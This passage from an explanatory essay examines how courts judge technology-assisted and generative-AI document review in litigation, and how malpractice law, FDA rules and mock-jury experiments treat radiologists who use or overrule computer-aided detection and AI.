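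For their own comparison, Grossman and Cormack used a 2009 exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Organizers gave research teams mock discovery requests and 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Grossman and Cormack examined one effort by H5, a search firm, and four by Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo. For each request, people read between 0.5 and 4.1 percent of the collection and used software for the rest.

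The organizers had also asked law students and professional reviewers to read samples of about 7,000 documents per request. The teams could appeal any label to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final. Grossman and Cormack scored both the technology-assisted teams and the human readers against the corrected labels. They also compared precision, the share of documents marked relevant that were relevant.

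| | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-assisted teams | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Manual reviewers | 59.3% | 31.7% |

On some requests the manual reviewers found as many relevant documents as the teams did, but on others they did far worse. They missed between 20 and 75 percent of the relevant documents, according to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, and only about 4 percent of the missed documents were of debatable relevance.

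The study had weaknesses. One author was scoring his own team, and results from two expert teams don't show what an ordinary law firm would achieve. The teams had a reason to appeal labels that hurt their scores, while nobody appealed on behalf of the manual reviewers. William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, reanalyzed the data and found that reviewers varied widely and that the best roughly matched the technology-assisted teams. The study is better evidence that manual review can be poor than that software always beats it. It also did not test software working alone, since a person had read every document the Waterloo team produced, so it offers little evidence about letting a machine make the final decision.

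### From permission to a duty to measure

Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck of New York soon cited the study in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first judicial opinion approving TAR. Grossman and Cormack reproduce the passage in *Selected Court Citations*. The defendant had more than three million documents to search. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, reports in its *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) that Peck approved TAR because the parties had agreed to use it, it was better than the alternatives, it saved money, and the defendant had proposed a transparent process. The defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to train the software, including irrelevant ones. Peck wrote that the federal rules "do not require perfection", but he also expected lawyers to design a process with proper quality-control testing.

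Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.*, Peck (2015) called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use TAR if it wants to. He quoted a Tax Court judge who thought courts should no more choose between human and software review than decide whether a paralegal or a senior attorney should read a box of paper documents. Judges still disagreed about whether a party had to reveal its training documents. Peck suggested that opponents could instead check the final recall estimate, gaps in the production and samples of the discarded documents. In *Rio Tinto*, the parties had agreed to exchange nearly all of this information, including the estimated recall.

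In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted to force the city to use TAR instead of keywords. Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but refused because the city only had to produce results that were reasonable and proportionate, and it could choose how. He thought refusing to use TAR was not yet unreasonable but might one day become so. That possibility resembles Judge Hand's reasoning about tugs without radios.

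England reached the same point in February 2016, when Master Matthews of the High Court approved TAR for about three million documents in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, with both sides' consent. He found nothing in the English rules against it and no evidence that it was less accurate than manual review, which would have cost far more. English judges have been more cautious about newer tools. In *Gormsen v Meta* (December 2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks but doubted whether large language models could handle a case that complex, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

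After American courts accepted TAR, they turned to testing it. In 2018, the court in the *Broiler Chicken* price-fixing litigation in Chicago adopted a validation protocol that Grossman had worked on as special master, an outside expert appointed by a judge. Someone who knew the case would read a mixed sample of documents that reviewers had marked relevant, documents they had rejected and documents nobody had read. This person would not know which group each document came from. The lawyers could then estimate recall for the whole review, including the effect of human mistakes.

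The *Diisocyanates* dispute turned on what such an estimate should include. Francis held that a party using TAR has to validate its search, and that the chemical makers' plan was unreasonable because it tested only the last stage. He used an example from Grossman, who was now the plaintiffs' expert. Of one million documents, 100,000 are relevant. Search terms capture 70,000 of the relevant ones, and TAR then finds 49,000 of those. Each stage has a recall of 70 percent, but

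0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

so the company could report 70 percent recall after producing less than half of the relevant documents.

Francis's second criticism was that the makers had software that could show what the latest batches contained, and unreasonably failed to use it. Lawyers can reasonably stop when the last few batches contain only minor invoices, whatever the recall figure, but they should continue if important documents are still turning up.

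He also rejected parts of the plaintiffs' plan. They wanted reviewers to continue until no more than 5 to 10 percent of the last two batches was relevant and nothing in them was new or important. He considered this rule too rigid. They also wanted the recall estimate to account for human reviewers' mistakes, but courts had generally not required that. The makers could choose another method as long as it was reasonable. The district judge adopted his report in September 2021.

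### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

In earlier disputes, people had usually labeled documents to train the software. LinkedIn skipped that step in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), in which subscribers to its Premium service accuse it of monopolizing its market and overcharging them. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the subscribers 25 search strings and said it would use a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR on the documents that matched. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that when the subscribers asked for details, LinkedIn answered that nobody had trained the tool on labeled examples and that aiR was making the final decision about each document's relevance. People were checking only samples from each category.

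With aiR, lawyers describe in ordinary language what makes a document relevant. A large language model then applies that description to each document's text and returns a recommendation, supporting passages and a rationale. ComplexDiscovery notes that Relativity, which makes aiR, advises lawyers to test their instructions on samples that people have reviewed. LinkedIn's review set held 204,444 documents.

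The subscribers asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler for three orders:

- LinkedIn must stop using search strings to cut down the collection before aiR saw it.
- LinkedIn must run aiR on all the files of its 19 custodians.
- LinkedIn must disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions.

They did not ask her to stop aiR from making the final decisions.

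Beeler refused all three requests. The subscribers worried that the search strings would exclude relevant documents before aiR could find them, which was the problem in Grossman's example. But they had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. Two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and she thought processing everything would cost too much. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the subscribers return to court if the two sides could not agree on changes.

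Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the error figures, and eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes both at length. First, an earlier order in the case required a party only to say that it intended to use TAR. Beeler classed aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had already disclosed more than it had to. Second, the subscribers were asking for discovery on discovery, meaning evidence about how an opponent searched rather than about the dispute itself. Courts dislike such requests and grant them only to a party that can show "a specific deficiency" in what it received. The subscribers had pointed only to the size of the review set.

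Peck, who had since left the bench for the law firm DLA Piper, welcomed the ruling in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026). He calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions, and an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. But nobody had argued against that use, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was reasonable, and her order binds no other court. Peck had also counted the defendant's openness in its favor in *Da Silva Moore*, whereas LinkedIn's opponents learned that people were checking samples but not how many errors they were finding.

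Other parties have obtained such figures by agreement. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same federal district that summer, the two sides agreed to disclose their AI instructions, validation calculations and elusion rates. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares the two cases and advises lawyers to ask for the figures at the start, while each side still needs something from the other. The parties in *Schulte* negotiated their order in 2023 without any terms for generative AI and never tried to amend it.

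### The refusal of "three-strata validation"

Seven weeks after *Schulte*, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled on how much testing a party must do. In *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation* (August 2026), the plaintiffs wanted the defendants to sample three groups, or strata, of documents: those reviewers had marked irrelevant, those they had marked relevant, and those excluded before the review began. The defendants agreed to the first, which is the ordinary elusion test. The court refused the other two, and Berman's *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* describes why.

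The court reasoned that Rule 26(g) concerns missing documents. Sampling the documents the defendants had marked relevant would show only how many irrelevant ones they were about to produce, and the rules do not forbid producing too much. The parties had already agreed to sample the excluded documents before the review started. The review could not have changed which documents were excluded, so the court saw no reason to test them again.

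The second point is sound as long as the first sample was good. The court was less convincing about documents marked relevant, because the number of relevant documents found is the numerator in the recall formula. Suppose one in five of the 3,000 documents in the earlier example was marked relevant by mistake. Then the search found only 2,400 relevant documents, and recall falls from 60 to 55 percent. Francis had noticed the same effect in *Diisocyanates* and suggested a cheaper remedy, which is for the court to expect a higher recall figure, perhaps 72 or 75 percent instead of 70, if nobody checks for reviewers' mistakes.

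### Why results could replace effort

Judges could accept sampling in document review partly because someone can establish the right answer, or something close to it, at a reasonable cost. A lawyer who knows the case can reread a discarded email and decide whether it was relevant. If the sample reveals too many misses, the discarded emails are still available, and reviewers can resume the search before the other side is harmed. A collection also contains thousands of similar items, which makes a random sample informative.

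Discovery also tolerates error. The parties in *Diisocyanates* broadly agreed that courts often consider an estimated recall of 70 to 80 percent reasonable, even though such a search may miss 20 to 30 percent of the relevant documents. No court would let a lawyer verify only 80 percent of the citations in a brief. Hand's formula supports the difference, because finding the last few documents can be expensive and many of them add nothing new. Sampling estimates average accuracy, which is less useful to a person affected by one particular decision, and the UK's data protection regulator does not accept spot checks as human involvement in decisions about individuals.

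A sample is a genuine check if a bad result would change what the lawyers do. The chemical makers' plan had faults, but it met this test because reviewers would go back to work whenever estimated recall fell below 70 percent. A firm that draws a sample, files the result and produces the same documents regardless is using statistics only to defend itself. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs to know what the sample showed and what the lawyers did next.

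### Courts seldom see the results

The main objection to the case law is that judges praise parties for measuring their searches but rarely look at the results. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the party that searched has the data needed to calculate elusion. After *Schulte*, the opposing party has to identify a specific gap before it can get the figures, even though they may be the best evidence of one. A search that missed 40 percent of the relevant documents would not look obviously incomplete to someone who had never seen the missing ones.

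Without the restriction, every party could audit its opponent's search, and lawyers would spend much of a lawsuit arguing about searches. Opponents can sometimes find gaps without an audit, for example through a reply to an email that was never produced or a document that turns up in another company's files. A lawyer who signs without a reasonable inquiry also risks sanctions. Toal and colleagues, who are litigators, argue that LinkedIn's use of aiR was defensible because of the process around it, including sampling and validation.

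But a judge who has not seen the results knows only that a process existed. Berman quotes a 2008 decision that called a lawyer's bare assurance that a search was effective "of little value to a trial judge". Once a party had done the test, disclosing the size of the discard pile, the size of the sample and the number of relevant documents in it would take little extra work and would not reveal the contents of any irrelevant document. Parties presumably resist because opponents might use bad numbers to start new disputes, but those disputes would at least be about evidence. As things stand, a party that negotiated badly at the start may never learn how well its opponent searched.

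### Should manual review face the same tests?

Peck insisted in *Rio Tinto* that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. If lawyers had to defend statistics when they used software but not when they read documents by hand, they would have a reason to choose manual review, which is slower and possibly less accurate. The evidence on manual review supports him, since two careful teams can disagree about most of the documents that at least one of them considers relevant.

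Courts can hold software and people to the same standard by demanding less from software or more from people. Beeler in effect demanded less from software, by giving generative AI the same deference that other methods receive. The *Broiler Chicken* court demanded more from people, by applying its protocol whether a party used TAR or had people read everything. Francis took a middle position. He thought a court might trust a properly instructed employee to search a paper file in a simple case, but that lawyers who rely on search terms have to validate their results just as users of TAR do.

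The *Broiler Chicken* approach fits the evidence better, at least for large collections. A blind sample measures missed documents the same way whether people or software missed them, and it takes little work compared with reading several hundred thousand documents. It would also show when human reviewers were worse than the software they were supposed to be checking. In LinkedIn's case, the people reading the samples were the only check on aiR, and the subscribers had no figures for those readers' accuracy either.

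## What does a radiologist owe to a mark made by a computer?

In LinkedIn's document review, software made the decisions and people checked samples of them. Radiologists started the other way around, reading every image themselves and using software to look for anything they had missed. This software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious areas on a medical image for the radiologist to consider. American radiologists have used it most on screening mammograms, which are routine breast X-rays of women without symptoms. A radiologist who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy.

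Most marks point to harmless tissue, so radiologists dismiss most of them. The legal difficulty arises when a woman develops cancer at a spot that the software marked and the radiologist dismissed.

### Read first, then look at the marks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the first mammography system, ImageChecker, on June 26, 1998. The approval order, in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, describes a system that helps only after the radiologist has finished an initial reading. That gives the following sequence:

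1. The radiologist reads the mammogram without any marks and forms a view.
2. The radiologist displays the marks.
3. The radiologist looks again at the marked areas on the original images and decides whether to recall the woman.

Hologic, which later sold ImageChecker, describes the marks in *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008). The software puts a triangle on clusters of bright spots that may be calcifications (small calcium deposits that sometimes indicate cancer), an asterisk on dense areas that may be masses, and a cross where it finds both. Clinics choose how sensitive to make it. At the middle setting, its sensitivity (the share of abnormalities it marks) was 96 percent for calcifications and 88 percent for masses, with an average of 1.5 false marks per case.

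Suppose 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software marks all five cancers. It will also make about 1,500 false marks, so only about one mark in 300 will point to cancer. A radiologist who recalled every woman with a mark would recall a large share of the women screened. A second look at a marked area takes seconds and is easy to justify under Hand's formula, but the mark alone is a poor reason for a recall.

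Having radiologists read an image before they see the computer's marks is meant to stop them from looking only where the software points. Radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports, from a small experiment, that computer-aided detection (CAD) may work better if radiologists cannot see the marks at first. The FDA has kept this sequence for some newer products. Its clearance for VisiRad XR, which marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays, describes the software as an aid "only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation".

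### How a manual becomes evidence

A patient's lawyer can show a maker's instructions to an expert witness and ask whether competent radiologists follow them, though the instructions do not settle what care requires. Since the FDA moved CAD to a less strict device class in 2020, its rules have required labels to describe the "intended reading protocol" in detail, as the copy in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* shows. Lawyers can therefore expect to find each maker's written account of how radiologists should use its product.

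ImageChecker's manual could help either side. Hologic told users to turn on the marks only after the first reading, so a radiologist who looked at them first would have to explain why. It also warned that marked areas may not be cancer and that interpreting them takes skill, which helps a radiologist who examined a mark and dismissed it. Finally, it warned users not to be "dissuaded from working up a finding" because the software had failed to mark it, which would count against a radiologist who noticed something suspicious and let it go for that reason. Hologic compared its product to a spellchecker, and the manual gives radiologists little excuse for a missed error.

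It would be hard to prove that a radiologist broke the first of these rules. The signed report looks the same whether the radiologist read the images before or after seeing the marks, so a court would need either the radiologist's admission or a workstation log showing when the marks appeared.

### *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*

The best-known American ruling on CAD involved a radiologist who had no marks to consider. Diane Gray had a screening mammogram in June 1998, the month the FDA approved ImageChecker. Dr. David D'Andrea read it and did not call her back for further tests. Doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer in March 2000, and it later spread to her lungs. She and her husband sued, arguing that the 1998 films showed suspicious calcifications that D'Andrea should have investigated while the cancer was still curable.

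One of Gray's two expert witnesses looked at Gray's original films from 1999 and 2000 before the ones from 1998. The other started with the 1998 films and noticed suspicious calcifications on them only after seeing a tumor in the same area on later films. She could not testify that D'Andrea had fallen below the standard of care. A defense expert who read the films in date order thought the calcifications were probably benign.

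A second defense expert, Dr. Michael Ulissey, had run the 1998 mammogram through a CAD system for the lawsuit, and the system marked nothing. He testified that when CAD leaves the calcium on a film unmarked, there is a more than 99 percent chance that none of it is malignant. He did not claim that the standard of care required CAD. In December 2002 the jury found that the Grays had not proved negligence.

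Gray died the following March, and her estate continued the appeal. In *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital* (2004), the Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the trial judge's decision to admit Ulissey's testimony. The estate first objected that the CAD result was hearsay, meaning a statement a person made outside court that a party offers to prove its truth. The judges answered that a CAD device is not a person and that its result was a scientific analysis of an X-ray. The estate also objected that nobody had shown the test to be reliable. Gray's lawyers had not raised this at trial, so the judges would reverse only for an error serious enough to cause a manifest miscarriage of justice. They found none, partly because Gray's own expert evidence was weak, and declined to decide whether the trial judge should have excluded the testimony.

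The court therefore did not hold that CAD results are reliable. Ulissey and the defense lawyer, Ronald Wilt, later wrote a journal article about the case with R. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer. According to Ridley, in *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door to future rulings*, they described the ruling as accepting CAD results as "reliable supportive evidence", which is more than the judges decided. Because D'Andrea had not used CAD, the judges had no reason to consider whether a radiologist may dismiss a mark, whether clinics must use CAD, or whether they must keep the marks.

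One strength of Ulissey's evidence was that hindsight could not have influenced the software, though it did influence Gray's experts. But his 99 percent figure is weaker than it sounds. If 5 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, more than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no malignant calcium, regardless of what the software marks. Gray was also not a typical woman being screened, because everyone at the trial knew that she had later developed cancer. The jury needed to know how often CAD misses cancers that are hard to see.

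### Marks that radiologists reasonably dismiss

Ikeda and colleagues (2004), from Stanford University and ImageChecker's developer, R2 Technology, measured this in a study that Brenner also co-wrote. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care*, they collected 493 pairs of mammograms. In each pair, the first had been read as negative and the second, taken about 15 months later on average, showed cancer. Five radiologists who did not know the outcome looked at the earlier mammograms. The team then ran CAD on the 172 areas where cancer later appeared but which no more than two of the five had thought worth a recall.

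| Radiologists who would have recalled the woman | Areas | Share that CAD marked |
|---|---|---|
| None of five | 82 | 29% |
| One of five | 51 | 49% |
| Two of five | 39 | 59% |
| All subtle areas | 172 | 42% |

CAD missed more than half of these subtle cancers, so an unmarked film is weak evidence that a subtle cancer was absent. It may be somewhat better evidence that calcifications like those in Gray's case were absent, because CAD detects calcifications more reliably than masses. The maker of a rival system, MammoReader, also found that its software often missed subtle lesions. According to the approval summary that Innolitics reproduces, the software marked 74 percent of early lesions that all three reviewing radiologists would have investigated, but only 46 percent of those that just one would have.

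Ikeda's team drew a different lesson, about marks that did appear. Five radiologists who didn't know the outcome would not have recalled women for 82 areas that later proved cancerous. CAD had marked about 24 of them. A lawyer could present any of those 24 as a cancer that the computer found and the doctor ignored, even though all five radiologists would have made the same decision as the doctor. Brenner argued that a mark should not change the standard of care for recalling a woman, because the test for negligence is "not accuracy, but reasonableness".

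That conclusion fits the way courts compare a professional with competent colleagues, but the study supports it only in part. The five radiologists judged the images before the team ran CAD, so the study does not show whether a mark in the right spot would have made them reconsider, as marks are meant to do. R2 Technology also had an interest in telling its customers that marks would not expose them to lawsuits. The results are good evidence that a radiologist can look carefully at a marked area and reasonably dismiss it, but a radiologist who never looked at the area could not use them as a defense.

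### Save the marks or discard them?

A court can tell whether a radiologist looked at a marked area only if it knows the mark existed. Many clinics threw the marks away. AuntMinnie's *CAD marks* (2005) quotes an engineer at R2 who believed that users of the company's computer-aided detection (CAD) systems had discarded more than 8 million results. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, said that neither the law nor professional standards required clinics to keep them.

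Leonard Berlin, who chaired a hospital radiology department in Illinois, thought a radiologist should state in the report that CAD was used and could discard the marks. He expected jurors to assume a radiologist had blundered if CAD had marked the place where a cancer developed. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified in malpractice cases, advised keeping the marks because a saved result might show that CAD had missed the cancer too, and a radiologist who had wrongly dismissed a mark could at least claim to have considered it. "You are better off defending a mistake," he said, than defending yourself without data. Brenner also favored keeping the marks, because a patient's lawyer could call discarding them spoliation, the destruction of evidence.

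Courts can punish a party for failing to preserve evidence (spoliation) by letting jurors assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable to that party. But the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a person can expect a lawsuit. A clinic therefore has a reasonable defense if it discards every result on the day of the reading, years before a patient complains. Its defense is weaker if it keeps only some results, and Freedman warned that such inconsistency "will not look good in court".

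In *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography*, Mezrich and Siegel (2013) surveyed radiologists about archiving the computer's marks. Of the 45 who answered, 82.2 percent worried that archived marks could bring more lawsuits or greater liability, 71.1 percent rarely or never archived them, and 24.4 percent did so routinely. Forty-five volunteers cannot represent all American radiologists. The online invitation also raised the subject of discarded marks as destroyed evidence, which may have attracted people who were already worried or made respondents worry. The answers do suggest that fear of lawsuits was common among radiologists who rarely or never archived marks. But Mezrich and Siegel did not ask whether fear was the reason, and some radiologists may have only wanted to save storage space.

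Discarding the marks makes it much harder to find out later what happened. If a woman's cancer appears a year after her mammogram, nobody can tell whether the software marked the spot and the radiologist dismissed it, whether the radiologist never looked at the mark, or whether there was no mark. Running the software again may not reproduce the original marks, because newer versions can give different results. With film, even the same version could give different results, because each scan differs slightly. MammoReader's maker repeatedly scanned films from 60 cancer cases, and the result for a given lesion in a given view matched the first run about 93 percent of the time. Digital images avoid the scanning problem, but only if the clinic keeps the raw image and can still run the old software.

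Discarding marks gives the radiologist less protection than it seems to. After *Gray*, a patient can also run CAD on an old mammogram, perhaps with better software than the radiologist had, and show the jury any mark it makes. Without the original result, the radiologist can't prove that the software used at the time marked nothing.

The archive is also useful outside court. Hologic told clinics to monitor how CAD affected their practice. A clinic that keeps the CAD marks can compare them with later cancers to find out how often its radiologists wrongly dismiss a mark, but a patient's lawyer would want to see that comparison too.

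### Custom got ahead of the evidence

By 2013, 79.5 percent of those who answered Mezrich and Siegel's survey question considered using CAD alongside a radiologist's own reading the standard of care in mammography. Their invitation to the survey noted that Medicare paid for CAD. In 2005, Gerald Kolb, a consultant to breast centers, had predicted that a jury would not believe a radiologist who said CAD was no help.

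But large studies had already found little benefit. In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues linked CAD to less accurate screening and found no difference in how many invasive cancers radiologists detected. In 2011 he found that CAD increased recalls, as Yee recounts in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. Recalls had also risen in the test described in MammoReader's approval summary, where ten radiologists recalled 15.1 percent of women without CAD and 18.1 percent with it.

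Stephen Taplin and his colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms each, with and without CAD. Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) reports that CAD did not help them find more cancers. It slightly reduced false alarms, which conflicts with Fenton's finding on recalls. But when CAD failed to mark a visible lesion, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read the same mammogram without CAD. Taplin thought they "may have been deferring to CAD", which Hologic later warned users not to do. Such a warning in a manual may settle who is at fault without changing how radiologists read images.

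Under Judge Hand's formula, radiologists had no duty to use a mammography tool that found no additional cancers, but a court that relied on custom might have required it anyway. Radiologists adopted the tool too quickly, whereas the trade in Hand's tug case was too slow to adopt a useful device.

### AI reading today

Newer AI does better. In a randomized trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers, with nearly the same rate of false alarms and 44 percent less reading work (Diagnostic Imaging, February 2025). In the full results, radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). If other screening programs get similar results, a clinic that refuses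 to use AI may eventually struggle to defend that choice in court.

In the trial, which took place in Sweden, the software scored each mammogram first, unlike in the old CAD sequence, and most women with low scores had one human reader instead of the usual two. The software's output therefore determined how much human attention a mammogram received. The American rule for CAD does not cover this use. It applies to tools that direct a radiologist's attention to parts of an image, and it excludes tools that triage or recommend a diagnosis. The FDA has separate categories for those tools.

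No American malpractice ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided how a radiologist must respond to an AI finding. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that experts know of few precedents, although mock jurors tend to blame radiologists who missed what AI had flagged. For now, American law generally holds physicians liable for negligence even when AI was involved (AJMC, 2026). In November 2026, the American Medical Association asked for federal and state laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

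### Software that a clinician can check

American device law does take account of whether a clinician can check software's recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision software for health professionals escapes regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

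- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

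CAD fails the first condition, so it remains a device however well its maker explains it. The FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, provided that a professional reviews and finalizes the draft. If the same software also analyzes the image, the FDA regulates it. This is a little odd, because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the place it points to, while checking a recommended treatment may require reading the studies behind it.

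To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the information it needs, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in testing. The output should also warn of missing or unexpected data about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA adds that time pressure makes automation bias worse. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined which decisions are "time-critical".

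This condition concerns what the maker intends and supplies. The FDA may expect a maker to test whether users can understand the explanation, but the exemption does not depend on how many doctors read it or how often they reject a recommendation. The condition could still matter in a malpractice case, because a doctor who followed a bad recommendation from exempt software would struggle to argue that checking it was impossible. The maker avoided device regulation by designing the software so that doctors could check its recommendations.

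## How do jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the machine?

A doctor who checks a machine's recommendation will sometimes wrongly reject it. Juries have decided lawsuits over driver-assistance systems, but hardly any verdicts show how jurors treat a doctor who wrongly overruled AI. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has only recently received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Researchers have therefore turned to mock juries, in which they describe an invented malpractice case to members of the public and ask whether the doctor took proper care.

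Verdicts would be scarce even if such lawsuits were common. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,779 closed American claims. About 66 percent were dropped or dismissed, and another 23 percent settled.

Lawyers settle claims partly by estimating what a jury would do. If a patient's injuries are worth $1 million and the lawyers put the chance of winning at 56 percent, the claim is worth $560,000 before legal costs. An AI warning that raises that chance to 73 percent raises the claim's value to $730,000, even if no jury ever hears the case. Expected verdicts can also change how doctors work, through hospital policies and insurers' advice. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that an average radiologist can expect a malpractice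 claim about every seven years.

### A missed abnormality, with and without AI

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published a large experiment of this kind in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They asked 652 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 others to judge one who had missed lung cancer. The first patient suffered irreversible brain damage and the second died. Participants read one of five versions of their case, chosen at random, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Anyone who answered no had sided with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

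| What participants read about AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and its false omission rate is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and its false discovery rate is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When AI had found what the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff rose by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13.5 points in the cancer case. Part of that increase may be justified, because a radiologist who is warned has more reason to look carefully. But they knew the warning was correct, which the radiologist could not have known at the time.

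The radiologist got little protection when the AI missed the same abnormality. The share of jurors siding with the plaintiff fell by about 6 points in the bleed case, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33), and by less than 2 points in the cancer case. An AI that caught the abnormality therefore hurt the radiologist's defense more than an AI that also missed it helped.

### What the error rates mean

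The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that are in fact normal. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that do contain the abnormality. Suppose software examines 1,000 brain scans and has the two rates that Bernstein's team used:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Half of the 100 flags are false, so the false discovery rate is 50 percent. Nine of the 900 unflagged scans contain a bleed, so the false omission rate is 1 percent.

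Stating these rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case. Among participants who read that AI had found the bleed, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent when they also learned that half of its flags were false. The rates seemed to help less in the cancer case, where the differences were 6 to 7 points. With only about 136 people in each group, those differences could be due to chance.

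In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains the results by saying that people tend to think "AI is magic" and sympathize more with radiologists once they know that it makes mistakes. That fits the results, but a 1 percent omission rate could also have helped the radiologist by making the software seem reliable. If such reliable software missed the bleed, participants may have concluded that the bleed was very hard to see. The team tested only one value of each rate, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

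A 50 percent false discovery rate does not obviously excuse anyone. In the example, 59 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, so a flag raises a patient's risk from about 6 percent to 50 percent. Under Hand's formula, a risk that high justifies quite burdensome precautions, such as asking a colleague to look. With mammography software, by contrast, perhaps one mark in 300 points to cancer. A radiologist who studied the scan and saw nothing might still reasonably distrust software whose flags are wrong half the time, but participants seem to have treated the figure mainly as a criticism of the AI.

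The false omission rate can mislead in the other direction. Like elusion, its equivalent in document review, it can be low just because the target is rare, as the defense expert's figure was in *Gray v. Fairview*. A patient's lawyer would probably prefer to tell jurors that the software in the example finds 50 of the 59 bleeds, or 85 percent.

### One reading or two

Bernstein and his colleagues next tested whether jurors care how the radiologist used the software. Their experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, had 282 participants. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors order a CT scan to rule out bleeding before they give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse. AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist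 reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

The abstract *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment in which all participants read about the same error and injury. Half read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist had looked once before seeing any AI result and again after. Of the participants told that the radiologist looked once, 106 of 142 (75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) of those told that the radiologist looked twice. If the number of looks made no difference, a gap that large would occur in about two experiments in 10,000.

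The 53 percent is close to the 56 percent who faulted the radiologist in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. Reading the scan before seeing the flag may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with AI, though the two figures come from different people in separate experiments.

The team did not ask participants for their reasons. Carey suggests that jurors punished the single reading because it looked like rubber-stamping, but the radiologist in that version had overruled the AI. Participants may have given credit for effort, or trusted an opinion more when the radiologist had formed it independently. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read twice was also the only one who read before seeing the flag. A third group, in which the radiologist looked twice after the flag, would have helped. The version participants preferred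 follows the order the FDA approved for mammography software in 1998.

### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

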